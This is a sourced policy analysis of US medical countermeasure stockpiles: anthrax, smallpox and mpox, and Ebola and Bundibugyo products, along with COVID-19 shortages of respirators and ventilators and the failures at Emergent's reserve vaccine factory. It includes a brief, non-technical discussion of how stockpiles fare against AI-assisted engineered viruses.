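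The two departments had discussed sharing in 2004 but disagreed about whether they could transfer the money, and they used different laws to protect the manufacturer from lawsuits. They signed an agreement in March 2008, according to GAO's follow-up. Sharing works only for products with a large regular user, so it would not work for anthrax antitoxin, for example, which nobody routinely needs.

GAO also found that officials had told the CDC to keep batches that had already expired for a possible emergency, although FDA rules prohibit using expired vaccine. HHS said in 2007 that it had never planned to use them. HHS later told GAO that it would keep expired doses in case the vaccine was needed, and GAO closed its recommendation to destroy them as "not implemented".

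### The newer vaccine and smaller orders

The FDA approved the improved vaccine, Cyfendus, in July 2023. It combines BioThrax's active ingredient with a substance that strengthens the immune response, and adults aged 18 to 65 need only two doses after exposure, alongside antibiotics. The evidence that it prevents disease after exposure comes entirely from animals. Emergent BioSolutions cites a 2026 medical report on its use after people in Wyoming inhaled anthrax, but a small number of natural exposures cannot show how well it would work after an attack.

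Emergent also makes Cyfendus, so the new product did not end the government's dependence on the company. After Emergent's COVID-19 troubles, BARDA still gave it a nearly $400 million contract for 18 months of anthrax vaccine, according to Endpoints News' *Emergent lands another big money contract from BARDA for anthrax*. More recent orders have been much smaller. Emergent announced Cyfendus orders of $50 million in December 2024, $30 million in September 2025 and about $24 million in 2026. The military also agreed to buy up to $21.5 million of BioThrax in 2026, according to Emergent BioSolutions (2026).

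The decline frees money for other threats but also affects the factory. In March 2024 Emergent furloughed about 130 employees in Lansing, Michigan, because it did not know how much Cyfendus the government would buy or when. Emergent BioSolutions' *Business Operations Update* (2024) acknowledged that the government had to balance several threats within the budget Congress provided. Emergent has few other customers for the vaccine, so if the government buys too little to keep the factory staffed, it may be unable to get more doses quickly after an attack.

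## Smallpox and Ebola countermeasures when related viruses appeared

BioShield bought products against anthrax, which someone had already used in an attack. It also bought vaccines and drugs against smallpox and Ebola, and relatives of both viruses later caused large outbreaks. Mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, spread around the world in 2022. Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus that caused the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, has been spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo since spring 2026.

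### The smallpox purchases

Before vaccination eradicated it, smallpox killed about three in ten people it infected. Officials worry that someone could use a hidden or recreated stock of the virus as a weapon, because few people under 50 have any immunity. The United States therefore stores more than 100 million doses of ACAM2000, a vaccine containing a live virus that multiplies in the body. ACAM2000 can inflame the heart and is dangerous for people with eczema or a weakened immune system, including many people with HIV.

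HHS wanted a gentler vaccine for those people. In 2007 it agreed, through BioShield, to pay the Danish company Bavarian Nordic $505 million for 20 million doses of the vaccine now called Jynneos, or about $25 a dose. Jynneos also contains a relative of the smallpox virus, but this one cannot multiply in human cells. A person needs two doses, four weeks apart. The FDA approved Jynneos in 2019 for both smallpox and mpox.

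BioShield also bought tecovirimat, an antiviral that hinders the virus's spread between cells. In 2011 it signed a $433 million contract with SIGA Technologies for 1.7 million courses, or about $255 a course. The FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018 under the Animal Rule.

### How 20 million doses became 2,400

When doctors confirmed the first American case of the 2022 mpox outbreak on 18 May, the Strategic National Stockpile held about 2,400 usable doses of Jynneos, enough for 1,200 people, the *New York Times* reported that August. The stockpile had received all 20 million doses from the 2007 contract, but they had expired.

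Officials had chosen not to replace the doses with more of the same frozen liquid, which had a shelf life of about three years, because Bavarian Nordic was developing a freeze-dried version that would last much longer. HHS decided to buy vaccine in bulk, leave it with the company in Denmark and have it freeze-dried later. A 2017 contract worth up to $539 million paid for more bulk vaccine and for the switch to freeze-drying. By 2022 the government owned enough bulk vaccine for roughly 16 million doses, but it was not in vials. The FDA did not approve the freeze-dried version until March 2025.

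For smallpox alone, this was a defensible gamble. The government avoided paying every three years for doses it might never use, and it still had ACAM2000 for most of the population. But ACAM2000 was a poor choice against mpox, which was spreading mainly among men who have sex with men, many of whom had HIV. Mpox also rarely killed, so few doctors would risk causing heart inflammation in a healthy patient to prevent it.

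Getting the Danish vaccine to patients took all summer. Bavarian Nordic had filled about 786,000 doses for the United States at a new bottling plant that the FDA had not yet inspected. The agency cleared the doses in late July. According to the *Times*, HHS was also slow to ask the company to bottle the department's bulk vaccine, and by then the company had promised its bottling line to other customers. Ten weeks after the first case, HHS had made about 1.1 million doses available, less than a third of the 3.5 million officials thought they needed. Officials expected the next half-million in October.

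On 9 August the FDA issued an emergency authorization to stretch the vaccine supply. Clinics could now inject a fifth of the usual dose into the skin rather than beneath it, so one vial could serve up to five people. New cases peaked at about that time. The United States recorded around 30,000 mpox cases in 2022, and many of those people were infected before they could get a vaccination appointment.

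The vaccine worked reasonably well. Nobody ran a randomized trial in the United States during the outbreak, so the estimates come from comparing vaccination rates among patients and uninfected people. Deputy and colleagues, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2023, used the health records of 2,193 patients and 8,319 comparable people without mpox to estimate that one dose prevented 36 per cent of cases and two doses 66 per cent. Two other American studies gave higher figures, of 68 and 75 per cent for one dose and 86 and 89 per cent for two. Vaccinated people may have differed from unvaccinated people in their sexual behaviour, which could make these estimates too high or too low. Many men also said they had reduced their number of sexual partners that summer, so the vaccine was only part of the reason the outbreak shrank.

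Jynneos therefore protected people against a virus that was not the main reason for buying it, but the United States had failed to keep enough doses ready. A few hundred thousand doses in refrigerators in May would probably have done more good than the million that arrived in July.

### Tecovirimat in people with mpox

The stockpile had plenty of tecovirimat in 2022, and doctors gave it to thousands of American mpox patients under a protocol for unapproved uses. Many patients recovered quickly, but most people with mpox recover without it. Two randomized trials later tested whether the drug helped.

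The first, called PALM007, took place at two hospitals in the DRC, where a more dangerous type of mpox circulates. The US National Institutes of Health and the DRC's national biomedical institute enrolled 597 adults and children and randomly assigned them to tecovirimat or a placebo for 14 days. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug. The main outcome, the time until all skin lesions had healed, was a median of seven days with tecovirimat and eight with the placebo, a difference small enough to be due to chance. About 1.7 per cent of participants died, with no difference between the groups. That was less than half the usual death rate among mpox patients in the DRC, which the organisers attributed to the good hospital care both groups received.

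The second trial, STOMP, enrolled patients with the milder type of mpox that spread in 2022, in several countries including the United States. Two-thirds of the randomized adults received tecovirimat. In late 2024, an interim analysis found that the drug neither healed their lesions sooner nor reduced pain, and the trial stopped enrolling. All patients with severe disease or badly weakened immune systems received tecovirimat because the organisers did not want to deny it to them, so STOMP cannot show whether it helps the people who need it most.

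ASPR's *Project BioShield Act at 20 Years*, from July 2024, lists "two smallpox antivirals used to curb the mpox outbreak" among the programme's successes. The first trial result for one of them, tecovirimat, came a month later. Doctors did use tecovirimat, but neither trial supports the claim that it curbed the outbreak.

These results do not rule out that tecovirimat would prevent deaths from smallpox. The FDA had relied on experiments in which more than 90 per cent of treated monkeys survived an infection that killed nearly all the untreated ones. The researchers had injected a large amount of virus into the animals' blood and usually began treatment within a few days. When they waited until the sixth day, only half the monkeys survived. People with mpox usually see a doctor after the rash appears, by which time the virus has been multiplying for a week or more. They also seldom die, so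 the trials mainly measured healing. PALM007 had about five deaths in each group, too few to detect even a halving of the death rate.

Tecovirimat might therefore still save lives in a smallpox outbreak, especially if people took it soon after exposure. But the monkeys in those experiments had mpox, which researchers used as a stand-in because smallpox hardly infects animals. Trials in mpox patients were the closest possible test of whether the animal results applied to people, and they showed no benefit in the outcome they could measure. The government has good reason to keep the drug, since it is safe and there are few alternatives, but planners should not assume that 1.7 million courses would save anything like 90 per cent of the patients who took them.

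### From the 2014 epidemic to licensed Ebola products

Several species of virus cause Ebola disease. The most common in outbreaks is Ebola virus, formerly called Zaire ebolavirus, which killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016. No licensed vaccine existed when that epidemic began. Canadian government scientists had protected monkeys with a vaccine about a decade earlier, but its development had stalled because it had no buyer.

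BARDA paid for manufacturing and trials of this vaccine, which the drug company Merck took over in late 2014 and now sells as Ervebo. In Guinea in 2015, researchers tested it by *ring vaccination*. Each time someone fell ill, the researchers identified the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, then randomly chose whether to vaccinate the group immediately or three weeks later. From the tenth day onwards, nobody in the immediate groups developed Ebola, compared with 16 people in the delayed groups. European regulators approved Ervebo in 2019, and the FDA followed that December.

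In 2017, BioShield committed $170.2 million to four Ebola products, two years before any of them was approved. They were the vaccine Ervebo, a second vaccine from Johnson & Johnson, and two antibody treatments, ZMapp and REGN-EB3. A trial in the DRC in 2018 and 2019 compared four treatments in 681 patients. About half of those who received ZMapp died, compared with roughly a third of those who received REGN-EB3 or another antibody, mAb114. The FDA approved REGN-EB3 and mAb114 in 2020, so by buying more than one treatment, BioShield had supported one that worked better than ZMapp.

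The evidence for Ebola vaccines and treatments is much stronger than the evidence for the smallpox drug tecovirimat, because Ebola outbreaks made human trials possible. ASPR reports that the first approved Ebola vaccine and the first approved treatment have since been sent to several outbreaks in Africa. All of the Ebola products were designed for the Zaire species of the virus.

### What existed for Bundibugyo virus

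Scientists identified Bundibugyo virus in 2007 after an outbreak in western Uganda, as described in Gavi's *Bundibugyo, the rare virus causing a deadly new Ebola outbreak*. A second outbreak followed in the DRC in 2012. Both were too small and too short to set up a treatment trial, according to *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75* (2026), a progress report from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat. In 2026, the virus still had no licensed vaccine or treatment.

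The first problem in the 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak was recognising the virus. GeneXpert, the test that health workers in the area used most, detects the Zaire species but not Bundibugyo. According to IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026), this substantially delayed the confirmation and isolation of cases. Suitable tests existed elsewhere, but Nuzzo argues in *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (2026) that there was no system for getting them quickly to the places that needed them.

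The DRC and Uganda declared outbreaks on 15 May, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency two days later. On 28 May WHO (2026) published its advisers' choice of products to test. For treatment, the advisers chose remdesivir, an antiviral, and two antibody products, MBP134 and maftivimab. For people who had been exposed but were not yet ill, they chose obeldesivir, an antiviral tablet.

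The advisers preferred a vaccine that used the same technology as Ervebo, with a Bundibugyo protein in place of the Zaire one, but they expected that it would not be ready for an efficacy trial for seven to nine months. A second candidate, ChAdOx1 BDBV from the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India, might be ready in two to three months if animal results supported it. The advisers called the evidence that Ervebo would protect people against Bundibugyo "limited and inconclusive" and recommended using it only in research.

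### How long each step took

| Date in 2026 | Days since WHO's emergency declaration | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 11 | WHO's advisers select candidates |
| 2 July | 46 | First patient joins the treatment trial |
| 16 July | 60 | First exposed contact joins the obeldesivir trial |
| 24 July | 68 | First volunteer receives ChAdOx1 BDBV in a UK safety trial |
| 31 July | 75 | WHO's advisers recommend an efficacy trial of Ervebo |
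| 23 October | 159 | Efficacy trial begins with Ervebo |
| 30 November | 197 | First contacts receive ChAdOx1 BDBV in the efficacy trial |

The early steps were fast by the standards of earlier epidemics. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) compares them with the response in West Africa in 2014. Lurie and Kelland both work for CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines for epidemic diseases. The emergency was declared 12 days after cases were first reported to WHO, compared with 138 days in 2014. The first volunteer received an experimental vaccine 80 days after the first reported case. In 2014 this took more than twice as long, even though work on a Zaire vaccine was already under way.

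Preparation explains much of the gain. The treatment trial, PARTNERS, used a protocol that researchers had agreed on in February 2024 for whichever virus of the Ebola and Marburg family caused the next outbreak. They had already used it once, for Marburg virus in Rwanda. In 2026 they only had to add annexes for Bundibugyo virus and the two countries. The vaccine also built on existing work because it used ChAdOx1, the technology behind the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine. The Serum Institute took 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials. It then made about 620,000 doses, at its own and its funders' risk, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

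IPPS listed those doses as stockpiled by day 75. The first person in the DRC received one four months later. In between, researchers had to obtain safety and immune results from volunteers, WHO's advisers had to review them, and the DRC's regulator had to approve the trial. CEPI was also short of money, and in August it still needed $128 million to keep its vaccine programme on schedule.

A lack of safety data can't have been the whole problem, though, because Ervebo took nearly as long despite having been on the market for more than six years. WHO's advisers changed their minds about the vaccine on 31 July, after seeing new results from monkeys and ferrets, and waived the usual intermediate trial (WHO, 2026). The first consignment reached Kinshasa on 21 August (Fletcher, 2026, *WHO Greenlights Two Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Vaccine Candidates For Phase 2/3 Trials*). The trial began nine weeks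 later. Ring vaccination depends on finding patients and tracing their contacts, and Lurie and Kelland describe surveillance and contact tracing in the DRC as far too weak to support the rollout of even an effective vaccine.

Meanwhile the outbreak grew. By 1 August there had been 3,748 cases and 1,657 deaths, according to UN News' *New Ebola vaccine trial launches as outbreak spreads in DR Congo* (2026). Cullinan's *Ebola At 100 Days* (2026) reported more than 5,515 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths around day 100. By 30 November the DRC had confirmed over 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). About two-thirds of the cases have come since the beginning of August, when hundreds of thousands of doses of an unproven vaccine were already in storage.

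That does not mean health workers should simply have used them. An ineffective vaccine could have led people to take more risks, and a harmful one could have destroyed trust in the response. But the trials could have started sooner, and how much harm the delay did depends on trial results that aren't available yet. WHO announced in November that the first treatment findings were due in the coming months and the vaccine results in early 2027 (allAfrica, *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances*, 2026). A third vaccine, from Moderna, is about to join the efficacy trial.

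The PARTNERS trial should show clearly whether the drugs work. Its organisers plan to enrol 700 to 1,000 patients and randomly assign them, in equal groups, to MBP134, remdesivir, both or neither. The main outcome is death within 28 days. About half of confirmed patients die, so a trial of this size can detect a useful drug far more easily than the mpox trials could have detected an effect on survival.

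### Why protection carried over in one case

A vaccine protects against a virus's relatives if the parts the immune system has learned to recognise are similar enough. Jynneos contains a whole virus, and many of its proteins closely resemble those of smallpox and mpox. Every smallpox vaccine depends on this cross-protection, because none contains the smallpox virus. Ervebo exposes the immune system to a single protein from the Zaire species of Ebola virus, and the Bundibugyo version of that protein is considerably different.

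It is too early to say that Ervebo has failed. *Antikörper nach Ebola-Impfung neutralisieren aktuelle Bundibugyo-Virusvariante*, from the German infection research centre HZI, reports that antibodies from people vaccinated against the Zaire species can neutralise the current Bundibugyo virus in the laboratory. *Ebola vaccine induces T cell cross-reactivity against Bundibugyo virus in humans* (idw, 2026) describes a similar cross-reaction in T cells, another part of the immune response. However, IPPS notes that vaccinated people have far fewer antibodies against Bundibugyo virus than against the Zaire species, and nobody knows how many are enough.

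The more useful difference between the two vaccines may be how much people knew in advance. Regulators had approved Jynneos for mpox three years before the outbreak, so in 2022 the only obstacle was supply. Basic questions about Ervebo and Bundibugyo virus were still open in May 2026. *New Studies To Test Whether Existing Ebola Vaccines Can Generate Immune Responses* (2026) describes four projects that will look for cross-protection in blood from thousands of people already vaccinated against Ebola. CEPI committed $4.17 million to these projects in August, about a fortieth of what BioShield committed to Ebola products in 2017. Researchers could have done much of this work in any quiet year since Ervebo's approval.

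The drugs have not followed the same pattern. Tecovirimat is supposed to work against the whole smallpox family, but its results against mpox were disappointing. Maftivimab is one of the three antibodies in REGN-EB3, the treatment that BioShield bought for the Zaire species of Ebola. In November, WHO planned to add maftivimab to PARTNERS. If it works, part of what BioShield bought will also be useful against a related virus.

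### What this implies for an engineered pathogen

Someone using AI to prepare an attack could try to copy a known virus, alter one or design a new one. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), who uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses jump between species, thinks altering known viruses is the main near-term danger. He argues that current tools can help moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses but cannot invent a wholly new one. He concludes that the "cornerstone" of defence is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses. He also doubts that model safeguards would hold back biological threats as well as they would cyberattacks, because the most important AI tools for biological design are not chatbots.

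If he is right, stockpiles against known viruses are a sensible starting point, since most attacks would involve a known virus or something derived from one. But Kaelber lists evading existing drugs among the changes that AI already makes easier, so an altered virus could match the stockpile less well than a natural relative would. Bundibugyo virus did not evolve to escape Ervebo, but an attacker could try to make a virus that escapes a particular product, and the US government publishes much of what it buys.

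This objection is strongest for products that depend on one feature of a virus, such as a single antibody. It is weaker for a vaccine that trains the immune system on many proteins, because an attacker would have to change much more of the virus while keeping it just as able to spread. One dose of Jynneos prevented perhaps a third to three-quarters of mpox cases among recipients, and even that partial protection would slow an epidemic considerably if enough people received it in time.

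A stockpile also makes an attacker's job harder even when it can be evaded. Copying the historical smallpox virus would be enough to cause a catastrophe if there were no vaccine, but because there is one, an attacker would have to alter the virus, produce the altered version and find out whether the change had worked. The bench trial of 2025 suggests that most novices would fail well before that point. Stockpiles for known agents therefore protect most against less skilled attackers, whose numbers AI seems most likely to increase, and least against a state or an expert team.

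Nuzzo draws a more critical lesson from the Bundibugyo outbreak, arguing that preparing for individual pathogens is not enough. If the world struggles to deploy tests for a known virus, she argues, it is unlikely to cope with a novel one. She wants tests that cover whole viral families, regional laboratories that can sequence an unfamiliar virus, and approval procedures agreed in advance. ASPR's plans have been shifting the same way, and it now ranks emerging respiratory diseases and drug-resistant infections as the highest priorities, above the traditional list of weapons agents.

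The two approaches are easier to combine than they appear from this argument. For the most dangerous viral families, a government could pay to test existing products against the close relatives and to take a candidate vaccine for each relative through animal studies and a small safety trial. The first safety trial of ChAdOx1 BDBV needed only 50 volunteers. A manufacturer could then keep the starting materials and make doses when an outbreak began, while doctors used an already approved trial protocol. This would cost far less than stockpiling a vaccine for every species. It would have removed several of the steps that delayed the response in 2026, but not all of them, as Ervebo's slow start shows.

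An engineered virus outside those families would leave responders without a matching vaccine, roughly as in the DRC in May. WHO said then that its priority was to stop transmission with the methods it had used for decades: finding and isolating patients, tracing their contacts, burying the dead safely and protecting health workers from infection. These methods work without a matching vaccine, but they require trained people and adequate protective equipment, and in the DRC they have not yet been enough to stop transmission.

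## Masks, ventilators and reserve factories in the COVID-19 pandemic

Long before COVID-19, the United States bought protective equipment for use in an epidemic for which it had no vaccine. In 2006 Congress paid for 104 million N95 respirators and 52 million surgical masks for the Strategic National Stockpile, as Holdren, Cassel and colleagues (2020) recount in *Recommendations for the National Strategic Pandemic Stockpile*. An N95 respirator fits tightly to the face and filters out at least 95 per cent of fine test particles, while a surgical mask fits loosely and mainly stops droplets. The government also paid companies to develop a cheap ventilator and to prepare factories to switch to vaccine production in an emergency. When COVID-19 arrived, most of the respirators were gone, none of the new ventilators had reached the stockpile, and one of the factories was not fit for large-scale production.

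### What happened to the respirators

The stockpile released its respirators as intended in 2009, when H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") spread around the world. ProPublica reports that it released more than 85 million, while the figures in CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* add up to about 98 million. Greg Burel, who ran the stockpile from 2007 to 2020, says in PBS's *Depleted National Stockpile Contributed to COVID PPE Shortage* that much of the equipment reached the states before the disease did.

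The government then failed to replace them. In 2011 the Obama administration asked for $655 million for the stockpile, about a tenth more than the year before. Republicans had just won the House of Representatives on a promise to cut spending, and Congress settled on $534 million. Automatic cuts across the government followed, and for 2013 the administration itself requested only $486 million. ProPublica calculated that by the end of Obama's presidency the stockpile had received $321 million less than it would have if Congress had kept funding at its 2010 level. Every year under President Trump, Congress gave the stockpile more than the White House requested, but still did not rebuild the supply of respirators.

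$321 million would have bought roughly 320 million respirators at about a dollar each. Officials probably would not have spent the money that way. When a congressman asked about the proposed cut for 2013, Kathleen Sebelius, then health secretary, replied that the CDC would prioritize replacing expiring drugs and vaccines for smallpox and anthrax. From 2015 to 2021, HHS committed nearly $5 billion of its ordinary funds to stockpile purchases, according to GAO. Three-quarters of that went to those two threats, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023).

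Officials favoured products that had no other buyer. A small company making an anthrax drug might close without government orders, whereas anyone could buy masks from an ordinary supplier. This policy makes sense for an anthrax attack on one city, when the rest of the country would still have masks to send, but not for a pandemic, when hospitals all over the world need masks at the same time.

### Twelve million respirators in early 2020

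In February 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators and 30 million surgical masks. Alex Azar, the health secretary, told the Senate that the country would need at least 300 million masks. On 3 March an assistant secretary in his department put the need at 3.5 billion, according to The National Interest's *N95 Mask is Key to Fighting the Corona Virus*. The stockpile's respirators were 4 per cent of the lower estimate and a third of 1 per cent of the higher one. Even the 104 million bought after 2006 would have met only 3 per cent of the higher estimate, so replacing them would have given hospitals some time but not prevented the shortage.

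Stockpile staff quickly sent out about 90 per cent of the stock relevant to the pandemic, in three shipments between 11 and 24 March, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023). The government then had to compete with other buyers for more supplies.

Officials had foreseen this problem. In August 2019, federal agencies and several states rehearsed an influenza pandemic in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. They concluded that manufacturers could not meet demand, that other countries would keep supplies for their own citizens, and that the United States made too little protective equipment to restock on its own. Reviews of the responses to H1N1 and Ebola had already recommended more domestic production. HHS circulated the exercise's findings in January 2020, the month of the first American COVID-19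 case.

Hospitals had little in reserve either. Most ordered supplies "just in time", keeping only enough for normal use because storage costs money, and manufacturers did the same with their materials. By the spring of 2020, hospitals were buying protective equipment from paint stores, car repair suppliers and beauty salons, and states were bidding against one another and the federal government.

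The inspector general also found that HHS had last completed its annual review of the stockpile in 2016. The department's plans focused on weapons agents and influenza. They did not provide for mass testing because planners expected to recognise influenza patients by their symptoms. People without symptoms can spread COVID-19, so the lack of tests made it harder to find and isolate infectious people.

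### The ventilator contracts

A ventilator pushes air into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe unaided. Hospital models are expensive and usually need a trained technician. In 2008 BARDA began looking for a portable model that would ideally cost less than $2,000 and that inexperienced staff could operate. According to ProPublica's *Taxpayers Paid Millions to Design a Low-Cost Ventilator for a Pandemic*, bidders had to show that they could make 10,000 in six months and promise to honour government contracts during a pandemic.

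BARDA received only a couple of bids and chose Newport Medical Instruments, a small company in California. In September 2010 it signed a contract to pay Newport $6.4 million in stages as the company met milestones. In May 2012 a much larger device maker, Covidien, bought Newport for $108 million and soon cut its staff. Rick Crawford, the lead designer, told ProPublica that Covidien asked him to finish the ventilator without any staff, and he took another job. Covidien obtained almost $2 million more from BARDA but then abandoned the project, which never produced a ventilator for the stockpile.

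Government officials and rival companies suspected that Covidien had bought Newport to stop its cheap ventilator from undercutting Covidien's own. ProMarket's *The Danger of No Antitrust Enforcement* agrees and says the country lost 40,000 planned ventilators because of the takeover. Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Did an 8-Year-Old Merger Cause Today’s Ventilator Shortage* argues instead that the government's price was unrealistic, since Newport could not deliver even after the two sides agreed on $3,000 per machine. Medtronic, which bought Covidien in 2015, also said Newport's prototype could not have met the government's price or specifications.

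The next contract casts some doubt on the argument about price. In September 2014 Philips agreed to develop a similar ventilator within three years for $13.8 million, and HHS got an option to buy 10,000 at $3,280 each. The FDA cleared Philips's design, but the company said it had spent more on development than the government paid, and it had more profitable versions to sell.

Philips fell behind schedule. The Obama administration extended the development deadline once, and the Trump administration three times. The FDA cleared the ventilator in July 2019, and HHS ordered 10,000 that September, with the first 2,500 due in June 2020 and the last in June 2021. In March 2020 the stockpile had none of them. Philips was already selling two commercial versions of the ventilator around the world, which the contract allowed.

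The House Subcommittee on Economic and Consumer Policy's *The Trump Administration’s Failures in Contract Management and Inept Negotiation* (2020), written by Democratic committee staff, found that on 21 January 2020, the day the CDC announced the first American case, Philips offered to speed up deliveries under the contract. HHS did not respond for six weeks. On 11 March it agreed to remove the intermediate deadlines, so Philips did not have to deliver anything until September 2022. Philips told the committee that it had delivered 200 ventilators in June 2020.

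The staff concluded that the stockpile would have held all 10,000 ventilators before the pandemic if the Trump administration had enforced the earlier terms. That assumes Philips could have finished its design on time. The contract allowed nine months between an order and the first delivery, so it would have required only 2,500 machines by April 2020 even if the government had ordered them on the day of FDA clearance. Philips could perhaps have gone faster, since its American plants were making 500 ventilators of all types a week in 2019. The company replied that it had never mass-produced the stockpile version, which would need lengthy trial runs, and that production depended on more than 100 parts suppliers.

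In April 2020 HHS signed a second contract with Philips, for 43,000 hospital ventilators at $15,000 each. The House staff considered them functionally identical to the $3,280 model and estimated that the government had overpaid by up to $504 million. That estimate assumed that Philips would deliver all 43,000, but HHS ended the contract a month after the staff published the estimate, and Philips (2020) announced it would supply only 12,300. By the staff's method, the overpayment on those machines was about $144 million.

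By then the country had a surplus of ventilators. HHS also cancelled 38,000 from two other manufacturers because the stockpile was full, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration cancels ventilator orders, saying stockpile is full* (2020). Earlier, in April 2020, when hospitals most needed ventilators, The New York Times reported that thousands in the stockpile did not work. Their maintenance contract had lapsed the previous summer.

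### Factories for an emergency

A vaccine factory takes years to build, so in 2012 HHS contracted with three organisations to have factories ready in advance, called Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. Emergent BioSolutions, the anthrax vaccine manufacturer, ran one in Baltimore. The drug company Novartis and Texas A&M University each ran one of the others. In an influenza pandemic, the factories were supposed to supply the first vaccine doses within four months. In normal times they would make drug ingredients for clinical trials and train workers, according to CIDRAP's *GAO to HHS*.

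The government committed about $400 million to the three centres, including $163 million over eight years for Emergent's contract. The centres paid 35 per cent of the construction costs, according to ASPR (2012). HHS could renew the contracts for up to 25 years. It also hired a network of companies to put vaccines into vials, which brought the total to nearly $440 million, according to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2014).

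This money built or converted the factories, but they also needed regular work. Before COVID-19, HHS paid the centres only to make small batches of drug ingredients for other manufacturers, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). Small batches give workers little practice in steadily making large quantities of a licensed product to FDA standards. A senior quality manager at the Baltimore plant acknowledged in September 2020 that it lacked this experience.

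In May 2020 HHS awarded Emergent $628 million to support COVID-19 vaccine manufacturing. The contract required the company to keep its reserved factory space, equipment and staff ready for production. Johnson & Johnson then agreed to pay Emergent $482 million to make its vaccine, and AstraZeneca agreed to pay $174 million. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, describes what happened next, drawing on the companies' internal documents.

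HHS had already received warnings. In April 2020 BARDA found substantial evidence that the plant did not meet manufacturing standards, and FDA inspectors found that employees lacked training for their jobs and that the plant did not separate its work areas well enough to prevent contamination. Robert Kadlec, who had argued for renewing BioShield in 2013, was by then the HHS official in charge of preparedness. He later told the subcommittee that nobody had informed him of these findings before the award.

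Emergent's own executives had doubts too. In June 2020 the head of manufacturing wrote that he had warned colleagues about the company's quality systems for several years. That summer Emergent hired temporary workers, most of whom had little or no pharmaceutical experience. In October and November it abandoned or rejected seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine because microbes had contaminated them. AstraZeneca sent specialists, who concluded that poor cleaning was part of the cause.

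Before an FDA visit in February 2021, Emergent employees removed labels warning of possible quality problems in batches of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The following month Emergent told HHS that it had contaminated millions of doses. The plant was making the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines in the same building, and material from one had got into the other. HHS stopped production from April to July and permanently ended AstraZeneca's production there.

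Johnson & Johnson's vaccine continued to have problems after the restart. In August 2022 the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022) raised the number of lost doses from 390 million to 525 million:

| Doses made at the Baltimore plant | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 and early 2021 | 240 million | Lost to poor quality control |
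| Before the April 2021 pause | 60 million | Expired in quarantine |
| After the restart | 90 million | Lost to poor quality control |
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 135 million | Rejected after a failed inspection |
| Before the April 2021 pause | More than 180 million | Released by the FDA |

About three-quarters of these doses never reached anyone. The US government had ordered several different vaccines in advance, so Americans could get doses from other factories. The losses therefore probably did more harm in countries that were still short of vaccine.

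HHS ended Emergent's contract in November 2021 after paying $330 million, about half of what the company could have received. It did not ask for the money back, because the FDA had released some of the vaccine. Johnson & Johnson ended its agreement with Emergent in 2022. According to the Texas A&M centre's history, the government also used the Texas site to expand vaccine manufacturing in 2020, and the university considers the programme a success.

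GAO recommended that HHS systematically assess the risks of this kind of manufacturing before replacing the programme, and HHS agreed. But the department had no dedicated funding for a successor, according to BioWorld's *US GAO says HHS lacks funding for pandemic response preparedness plan*.

### The yearly cost of staying ready

Respirators expire, ventilators need maintenance, and factory workers lose skills they seldom use, so the initial spending on equipment and factories covers only part of the cost of staying ready.

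N95 respirators typically last only about five years, so the government has to keep replacing them, as it did anthrax vaccine. To hold 300 million at a dollar each, it would have to buy 60 million a year for $60 million, plus storage. Holding 3.5 billion would cost $700 million a year, almost exactly what the White House requested for the entire stockpile in its 2021 budget. A reserve factory's yearly costs are harder to calculate, because it must make enough of some real product to keep an experienced workforce.

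These payments are easy to cut because nothing visibly goes wrong in most years. The official who cuts them may have left long before a pandemic reveals the consequences. Spending the money is also politically risky. Lewis Rubinson, a doctor who took part in early government-sponsored studies of ventilator needs, told ProPublica that if officials had bought a million ventilators, reporters would have written about "the boondoggle of all these devices that never got used".

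After a disaster, large sums arrive all at once. Congress gave the stockpile $17 billion in March 2020, when prices were highest and supplies were scarcest. Products bought in the same year also tend to expire together, so the government faces a large replacement bill several years later, when public interest has faded.

Steadier funding would not have prevented every failure. HHS gave Philips repeated extensions and ignored the company's offer to speed up, and it hired Emergent despite poor inspection results. These were management failures, and a larger annual budget might have paid for more failures like them.

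### Rotating stock and sharing it with the states

The government can reduce waste by rotating the stock through people who use the product every day. It buys fresh respirators, sells or gives the oldest ones to hospitals before they expire, and so pays mainly for storage and handling. GAO had proposed a similar arrangement for anthrax vaccine, with the military as the regular user.

Ordinary demand limits how much stock the government can rotate. Suppose hospitals use 50 million respirators a year and accept only those with at least a year of their five-year shelf life left. The government could then rotate at most four years' demand, or 200 million. Anything beyond that would expire in the warehouse. Hospitals would also have to accept the models in the stockpile, which is inconvenient because each worker needs a fit test for each model.

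The federal government now wants states to take on more of the stockpiling. According to ASPR (2026), stockpiles held by states, cities, tribes and territories should be the first source of products that are normally for sale, while the federal stockpile concentrates on specialised products. Local stocks can reach hospitals faster, and states can choose what suits them. The federal stockpile is offering states some supplies and equipment, but ASPR acknowledges that they have no dedicated federal funding to set up or maintain their own stockpiles.

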